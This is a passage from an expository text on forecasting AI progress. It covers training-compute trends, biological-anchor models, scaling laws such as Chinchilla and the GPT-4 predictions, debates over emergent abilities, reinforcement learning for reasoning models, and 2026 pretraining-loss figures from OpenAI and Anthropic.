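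In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with newer prices. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest training run would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021 and about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023. By June 2026 it would have cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If the price of compute halved every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would have run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 training a single model would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

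The trend broke long before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. Lohn and Musser thought it had probably cost about $4.6 million, a tiny fraction of what Carey believed a company could afford. *Summary of Scaling AI*, published later by CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, also found that the compute behind the largest models had grown more slowly since the start of the decade.

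Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected researchers to turn from ever larger models to better algorithms and specialised systems such as AlphaFold. Compute did grow more slowly, as they had also predicted, but still fast enough for the leading companies to keep relying on it.

### How fast compute really grew

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 important systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. It found that compute had doubled about every twenty months before 2010 and about every six months since. It also identified a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute in that group doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

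These large systems explain why earlier estimates disagreed. Around 2016, big companies began to spend far more than anyone had before, and the largest systems jumped above the old trend. OpenAI's trend line started before the jump and ended soon after it, so a single increase in budgets made the yearly growth look faster than it was. Alex Lyzhov started from 2018, after the jump, and found a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues say they first chose the large systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. With fewer than twenty such systems, they could not rule out that the slower growth was noise.

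Over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 40 billion, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million.

Sevilla went on to lead Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, and it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs may well have gone unreported since then, because companies now publish few details about training.

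Grok 4 provides a check on the older trends. If OpenAI's doubling time had held from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 3 × 10³¹ operations, some 50,000 times as many as Grok 4. Sevilla and colleagues' ten-month doubling for large systems gives about 10²⁶, a fifth of Grok 4's total. The actual doubling time was about eight months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 and just under six months from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The rate depends a good deal on the starting point, even though compute is the quantity that forecasters measure best.

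### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Growth in compute helps to predict AI progress only if compute drives that progress. Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument that it does in *The Bitter Lesson*. He claims that in seventy years of AI research, the most effective methods have been general ones that use more computation. He argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs because it helps within the few years of a project. Meanwhile, compute gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use much more of it soon does better. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, names search and learning as the two methods that repeatedly perform best.

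The history of computer Go supports Sutton's argument. Programs built on hand-entered patterns lost to programs that used tree search, and AlphaGo improved when DeepMind stopped training it on human games.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that deep learning still depends on human contributions, though in different places. Networks like AlexNet recognise objects partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat remains a cat when it moves across the picture. People also choose each network's structure and label its training examples, and a network needs far more examples than a child does. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing, so researchers could not count on a continued supply of cheap compute.

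AlphaFold fits Brooks's account, since it depended on decades of laboratory work and a design specific to proteins. The transformer partly supports both accounts. People had to invent it, but it became so important largely because it could make good use of enormous amounts of compute. Companies made up for the slowing of Moore's law by buying many more chips, which they can keep doing only while they have the money.

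Even if Sutton is right, his lesson gives no date, because he does not claim that any particular amount of compute produces any particular ability. Scaling laws do not give a date either, because they do not establish which test result would amount to AGI. Rapid growth in compute may even be a reason for less optimism about further progress, according to an argument by Ben Garfinkel described in the forum post *On AI and Compute*. If it took 300,000 times as much compute to get from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a further increase may achieve less than people had assumed.

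### Biological anchors

Predicting a date from the growth of compute requires an estimate of how much would be enough. The human brain is the obvious reference point because it is the only working example of general intelligence. Bostrom had compared the brain with the speed of a computer, but Carey compared it with an entire training run. He used a median estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second for simulating a brain, so simulating one for the eighteen years of childhood would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. He noted that the largest training runs would pass this figure within 3.5 years if OpenAI's trend continued.

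Grok 4 almost reached the first threshold in 2025. It could answer difficult scientific questions, but it could not learn a new job the way an eighteen-year-old can. This doesn't refute Carey, whose comparison applied only to an AI system that learns as efficiently as a brain. He also noted that AlphaGo Zero needed the equivalent of about 300 years of play to become superhuman at Go. He therefore considered a second threshold, about sixteen times higher, and thought AGI might arrive before or after it.

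Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a much more detailed model in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system need not be superintelligent. Her model works as follows:

1. Estimate R, the compute needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
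2. Estimate A, the factor by which better algorithms will have reduced that requirement by a given year. Cotra assumed that they would halve it every two to three years.
3. Estimate H, the number of operations a dollar will buy in that year. She assumed that this would double about every two and a half years.
4. Estimate S, the most that anyone will spend on one training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

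Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

S × H ≥ R / A.

R is by far the most uncertain of the four, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. The lowest anchor, weighted 5%, is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. This is about 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs 10¹⁵ per second, a thousandth of Carey's median. The highest anchor, weighted 10%, is the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations.

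Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three anchors between those extremes. For each, she considered a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated how much training it would need from the way existing networks learn. The estimate depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that runs a company may have to wait a year. In Cotra's model, tasks with feedback after months or years need about a million times more compute than tasks with feedback after seconds. She gave another 10% to an anchor based on the information in the human genome, and the last 10% to the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

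The result was a probability for each year, with a median around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that training with quick feedback was more likely to produce such AI than she had assumed.

Cotra's assumptions about the growth of inputs have also turned out to be too cautious. She expected AI chips' performance per dollar to double every two and a half years, but Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. She expected training costs to double every two years, and Epoch AI finds that they are rising 3.5-fold a year. With her original thresholds, this faster growth would make her forecast date earlier.

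Yudkowsky objected to the thresholds themselves in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He compared the method to predicting AGI for the year when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because the brain runs on about 20 watts. In 1988, Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's processing power to predict human-level machines around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the compute required depends mainly on what researchers know, so a better idea could reduce it by an amount that can't be predicted from biology.

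Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the model to set loose bounds on the date rather than relying on its median. He agreed that people might well find a way to build AI with much less computing power than the anchors suggest. But some of the anchors are very high estimates of the computing power AI might need, and the model still rated transformative AI more likely than not this century, so he saw it mainly as a reason to doubt that AGI must be very far away.

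This use of the model is reasonable but modest. It provides evidence against the view that AI will certainly take centuries, but is little help in judging whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2060. It also depends on the assumption that enough compute, used with roughly current methods, will eventually produce general intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala had made the same criticism of the argument "Moore's law, hence AI".

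### What the threshold does to the date

If AGI takes 10²⁹ operations, companies need 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training runs continue to grow fivefold a year, that would take log(200) / log(5), or about 3.3 years. If AGI takes 10³⁵ operations, companies need 200 million times as much compute as Grok 4 used, which would take about 12 years at the same rate. Both thresholds are well inside the range of Cotra's anchors.

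Now suppose that better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, then grows fifteenfold a year. The waits shorten to about two years and seven years.

In this example, the wait depends more on the threshold than on the growth rate of compute. The longer wait is 14 years with fourfold growth and 11 years with sixfold growth, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. That is a difference of three years, compared with almost nine between the two thresholds. Under exponential growth, getting a threshold wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred changes the wait little. But these two thresholds differ by a factor of a million, and Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by seventeen powers of ten, or about 56 doublings.

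### How much algorithms improve

The threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less compute a later system needs to match an earlier one. Lohn and Musser cite a study of image recognition in which developers in 2018 could match AlexNet with a twenty-fifth of its compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, with an interval of five to fourteen months. The eight-month estimate is equivalent to an almost threefold improvement a year.

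More recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability was falling. They describe their estimates as still broadly consistent with earlier ones. In a rough analysis in late 2025, Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, estimated that the compute needed was falling about 60-fold a year. In the example above, that rate would shorten the wait for 10³⁵ from seven years to a little over three.

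Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with abilities that some model already has. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, which makes catching up much easier than developing an ability first. Predicting when AI will do something new requires the rate of progress toward abilities that no model has yet, which is harder to measure and may well be lower. If it is lower, multiplying 60-fold progress by the growth in compute would give a date that is much too early.

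Better training methods sometimes make the largest training run smaller. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Edelman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* that the newer model probably took less compute to train. Until 2024, developers spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then found that it could greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Models trained this way are called reasoning models because they write out long chains of working before they answer.

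Companies had so far spent little on this second stage, so extra compute there achieved more than extra pretraining. But scaling it up on a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken time, and competitors were releasing new models every few months, so OpenAI used a smaller model. Edelman and colleagues expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, because the easy gains from reinforcement learning would not last.

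*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model but did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found through experiments. Those experiments also use a lot of compute, so the size of the largest training run is an increasingly poor measure of how much compute a company uses to improve its models.

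### Money, chips and power to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the growth in compute can probably continue until 2030. The most likely reasons for a break from this trend are a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research, which would speed up the growth.

Funding for computing power has continued so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Customers pay for a growing share of such spending. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue, extrapolated from recent months, tripled in a year to over $40 billion.

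The two thresholds in the example differ greatly in cost. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If a run of Grok 4's size costs $500 million and costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10²⁹ operations would cost about $30 billion. Anthropic already spends on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. On the same assumptions, a run of 10³⁵ operations would cost more than ten times the world's annual output. If AGI needs that much compute with today's methods, companies cannot reach it by continuing the present trend in spending.

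Chip supply may limit growth sooner. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while that of the largest training runs is growing 5-fold. If both rates held, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would double every year and be sixteen times as large after four years. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to reach this limit within a few years, because so far they have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. After that, they could keep growing at the same speed only if chip production grew faster, and investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In 2025 the main bottlenecks were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

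Developers have also increased compute by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a developer could instead start later with better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Companies will then need more chips in each run, and data centres to house them. The largest data centres already draw almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a very large one usually takes one to three years to build, although xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

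The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure used in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. If a training run achieves a third of that speed, as OpenAI assumed in 2018, Colossus 2 could perform about 10²⁸ operations in nine months. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ in the same time. If the computation used in training grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach 10²⁹ operations in late 2028. A company would then need more than three times Hyperion's capacity, several sites working together, or chips that do less precise arithmetic faster.

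*Slowdown After 2028* argues that growth in training compute will slow after that year. If it does, difficult thresholds would be reached much later, with little change to the dates for easy ones. Performance per dollar is growing by 49% a year. If spending stopped rising once a company had trained a model with 10²⁹ operations, better chips alone would take another 35 years to make 10³⁵ operations affordable. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the wait would be about nine years, but researchers would have to sustain that progress while the compute for their experiments grew more slowly.

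## Predicting a model's results before it is trained

Forecasters who know how fast compute is growing still have to work out what the extra compute will achieve. Developers can often predict a language model's loss quite accurately before a large training run. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 10% the loss is 2.3, and at 100% it is zero. Developers average these values over a large amount of text, preferably text that was not in the training data. They sometimes report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2,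 the same as if the model always split its probability equally between two tokens, one of them correct.

### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest about 16 billion, and they learned from between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The researchers then fitted a formula to the results:

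L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since someone with complete knowledge of English still can't always tell which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens.

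For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the second model needs a hundred times as much compute as the first. The part of the loss that better training can remove falls by about half, from about 0.25 to 0.12. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers could train the second model a little less than three years after the first.

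Developers can also use the formula to divide their compute between a bigger model and more data. An earlier scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Companies followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens, for which the newer formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, and that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times the data, would do better with the same compute.

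They trained that model, which they called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. Chinchilla was more than four times larger than any model in the experiments, so training it tested the extrapolation.

### How far to trust the formula

The 2020 law had also looked regular over a wide range of compute, yet following it still led to poor choices. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The earlier researchers used one schedule for every model and took some results from partway through a run. A shorter run with its own schedule would have produced better results than these, so they underestimated what a model could learn from less data.

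The 2022 formula also had mistakes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The formula implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The reported margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. These errors arose because the published exponents were rounded, which matters when they are applied to numbers in the billions, and because the fitting software had stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead researchers later confirmed.

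Besiroglu and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI, fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

In their version, the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. For the example above, the predicted loss is 1.97 for the smaller model and 1.89 for the larger one. The two versions' predictions differ by less than 0.04 for a model of Chinchilla's size and by about twice as much for the larger model. With the original constants, the larger model's predicted loss is slightly below the minimum possible for any model under the new constants, though that minimum has a standard error of 0.03.

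Studies of scaling laws often disagree. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, training, evaluation and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. It also found that papers often leave out details other researchers need to check those conclusions.

Another limitation of the formula is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that had read each piece of text about once. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens. A developer who runs out of new text has to reuse old text or generate more, and the fitted constants may not hold in that case.

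Developers also don't always want the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once customers are using it.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known public test of a scaling law. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, fitted a curve to their losses and extended it to the compute planned for GPT-4. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of that compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results. The prediction was very accurate when tested on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in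 the training data.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write programs, which is closer to something a user would notice. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted the relationship

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A small model that improves from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to once in a hundred still fails almost every time, but the logarithm changes as much as it does when a model goes from 10% to 100%.

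This method requires a measurable pass rate for the small models, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one it chose to show in a chart. Its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI ran this test on its own model and did not publish the model's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

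A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among several earlier models, the larger ones did worse at this. Extending that trend would have meant predicting a still lower score for GPT-4, but it did far better than any of them. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". It also published no prediction for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom tenth.

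### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that the loss of large language models is predictable but their abilities are not. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with up to about 6 billion parameters got under 1% of these sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Loss fell smoothly across the same range of model sizes.

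Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in the same year. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If many important abilities are emergent, a forecaster can watch the loss fall for years and still be surprised by what the next model can do.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Most of the reported cases used scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of a completely correct answer is then that probability raised to the tenth power:

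| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model whose accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% seems to make almost no progress. Between 90% and 99%, it seems to learn the task all at once. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, most of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

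Their argument explains a good deal, and OpenAI's success with HumanEval supports it, since the regular trend there appeared with a more sensitive measure than the share of problems solved. But people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. A forecaster can convert accuracy per token into accuracy on the whole answer, but the conversion magnifies small errors. If the forecast is 90% per token and the actual figure is 93%, the success rate on a ten-token answer is 48% instead of the predicted 35%. The effect is far greater for longer answers. At 90% per token, a model almost never gets all of a hundred tokens right, while at 99% it does so about 37% of the time.

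*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a 40% probability answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one.

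Many abilities probably do develop gradually, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but Wei and colleagues were right that people often fail to predict them. Researchers can use a smooth curve to predict an ability only if they have thought to measure it and their small models already succeed at it occasionally. The small models did not solve the 15 hardest HumanEval problems even occasionally.

### How reasoning models are trained

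The scaling laws so far describe pretraining. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, much of the progress has come from the second stage of training, the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. OpenAI has said little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method when it released R1 in January 2025. In outline, the training works like this:

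1. The pretrained model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical solution or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several solutions, each with a long chain of working before the final answer.
3. A program gives each solution a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for that problem. It makes the tokens in the better solutions more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

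If a model tries a problem sixteen times and succeeds four times, the average reward is 0.25. The four correct solutions are 0.75 above the average and the twelve wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so each success changes the model more than each failure does. If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Nobody has to grade the model's reasoning steps or show it how to reason. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any human-written solutions, and its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Its reasoning also grew longer during training. Like AlphaGo Zero's training, the method needs a program that can tell which attempts succeeded, so it is harder to apply to a business plan or a research proposal.

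### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a scaling law for this second stage. They trained language models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and set aside 1,000 of them for testing. At regular intervals, they had the model try each test problem sixteen times and recorded its average pass rate. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

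The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = S + (K − S) / (1 + (M / C)^r)

S is the pass rate at the start, K is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited training, C is the compute used so far and r sets how steep the curve is. M is the compute that produces half of the total gain. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, and r is 1. It scores 40% after 1,000 hours, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000, so the first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points and the next adds about 3. Jones's Hex programs had improved in a similar way.

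In the largest test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the results for the rest. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted the results up to 45,000 hours.

These are good predictions, but much less ambitious than OpenAI's for GPT-4. OpenAI predicted a new model's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its beginning, over a range of two or three times the compute. They left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training because including them made the fit less stable. The extrapolation worked for training methods that remained stable, but some methods were not stable.

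The ceiling depends on the method. Computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods looked better in short runs but had lower ceilings, so a developer who relied on short runs without fitting a curve might have chosen the wrong method. Other changes made the model improve faster but barely affected its ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to include these results, reports that the larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and then passed it. A curve fitted to one model therefore does not show how much reinforcement learning can improve the next one.

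### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to use compute. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that a model trained this way learns a thousand to a million times less information per hour than in pretraining.

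The information may be more useful, since the model learns from its own mistakes on tasks people care about. Ord therefore also looked at the results. Using charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, he estimated that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement a model gets from thinking 100 times longer about each problem.

If this is so, developers made fast progress because they had used so little compute on the second stage. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Increasing it tenfold would have raised the total training compute by about a third, but a second tenfold increase would have made that new total about three and a half times as large. Developers can therefore make such jumps only a few times before the total rises steeply. Khatri and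 colleagues also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Like Ord's analysis, the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues implies that each further tenfold increase in compute eventually yields less. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Khatri and colleagues found that better methods and larger models can raise the curve's ceiling, while Ord estimated the returns from adding compute to existing methods. A forecaster who extends the faster trend that began with reasoning models has to assume either that cheap increases in compute will continue or that better methods will replace them.

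### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI measured the losses on its internal code, so they are not comparable with those in the Chinchilla study.

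About a third of the fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of the rest came in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss because it was larger. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, mainly from the switch to reasoning models. The loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3.

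Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives some of the figures from his article. They compare the loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score:

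| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise scores ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at nearly the same loss.

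These results show that the second stage achieved a great deal at first, but they don't refute Ord, whose argument was about how much compute further increases would take. The figures can't settle that question because they don't separate the compute used in each stage. OpenAI later returned to improving pretraining, which fits Ord's view fairly well. When Transformer reported on the doubts that followed GPT-4.5, it had quoted Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, as saying that "pre-training isn't dead", and the losses from 2026 support him.

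The timing of the latest advances also suggests that pretraining matters. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. That model had presumably also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the lower loss may not be the only reason for the results.

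There are doubts about the loss figures too. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it had little suitable text to test on. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token covers more text, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is just as good.

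### From a predicted loss to a date

A developer who knows the training method, the data and the budget can predict the next model's loss well. Predicting the loss several years ahead also requires assuming that the method will stay roughly the same, but it has changed at least twice since 2020. Chinchilla changed how developers divided compute between model size and training data, and o1 led them to spend more of it on reinforcement learning. Forecasters could not have predicted the second change from the losses of models trained before 2024, because reinforcement learning doesn't change the pretraining loss.

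The amount of compute used to train a good model has also changed. IT之家, citing Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. That is under a fifth of what Grok 4 used in 2025. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He thinks AI systems could discover many improvements to pretraining as early as 2027. If they do, the loss might fall much faster than any curve fitted to past models would predict.

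Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we could not predict when superintelligence would arrive, because nobody knows which loss corresponds to it. Pachocki links GPT-3.5's loss to fluent conversation, GPT-4's to useful step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 to major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. But he matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those levels. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

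OpenAI also does not know how low the loss can go on its own data. It cannot reach zero, because text and code are never completely predictable. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the limit, even though each small reduction may then bring a larger gain in ability. A forecaster who sees the curve flatten could therefore conclude that AI has little room left to improve just as it is becoming much more capable. Pachocki expects the next major abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

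## Forecasts of exam scores, mathematics medals and arrival dates

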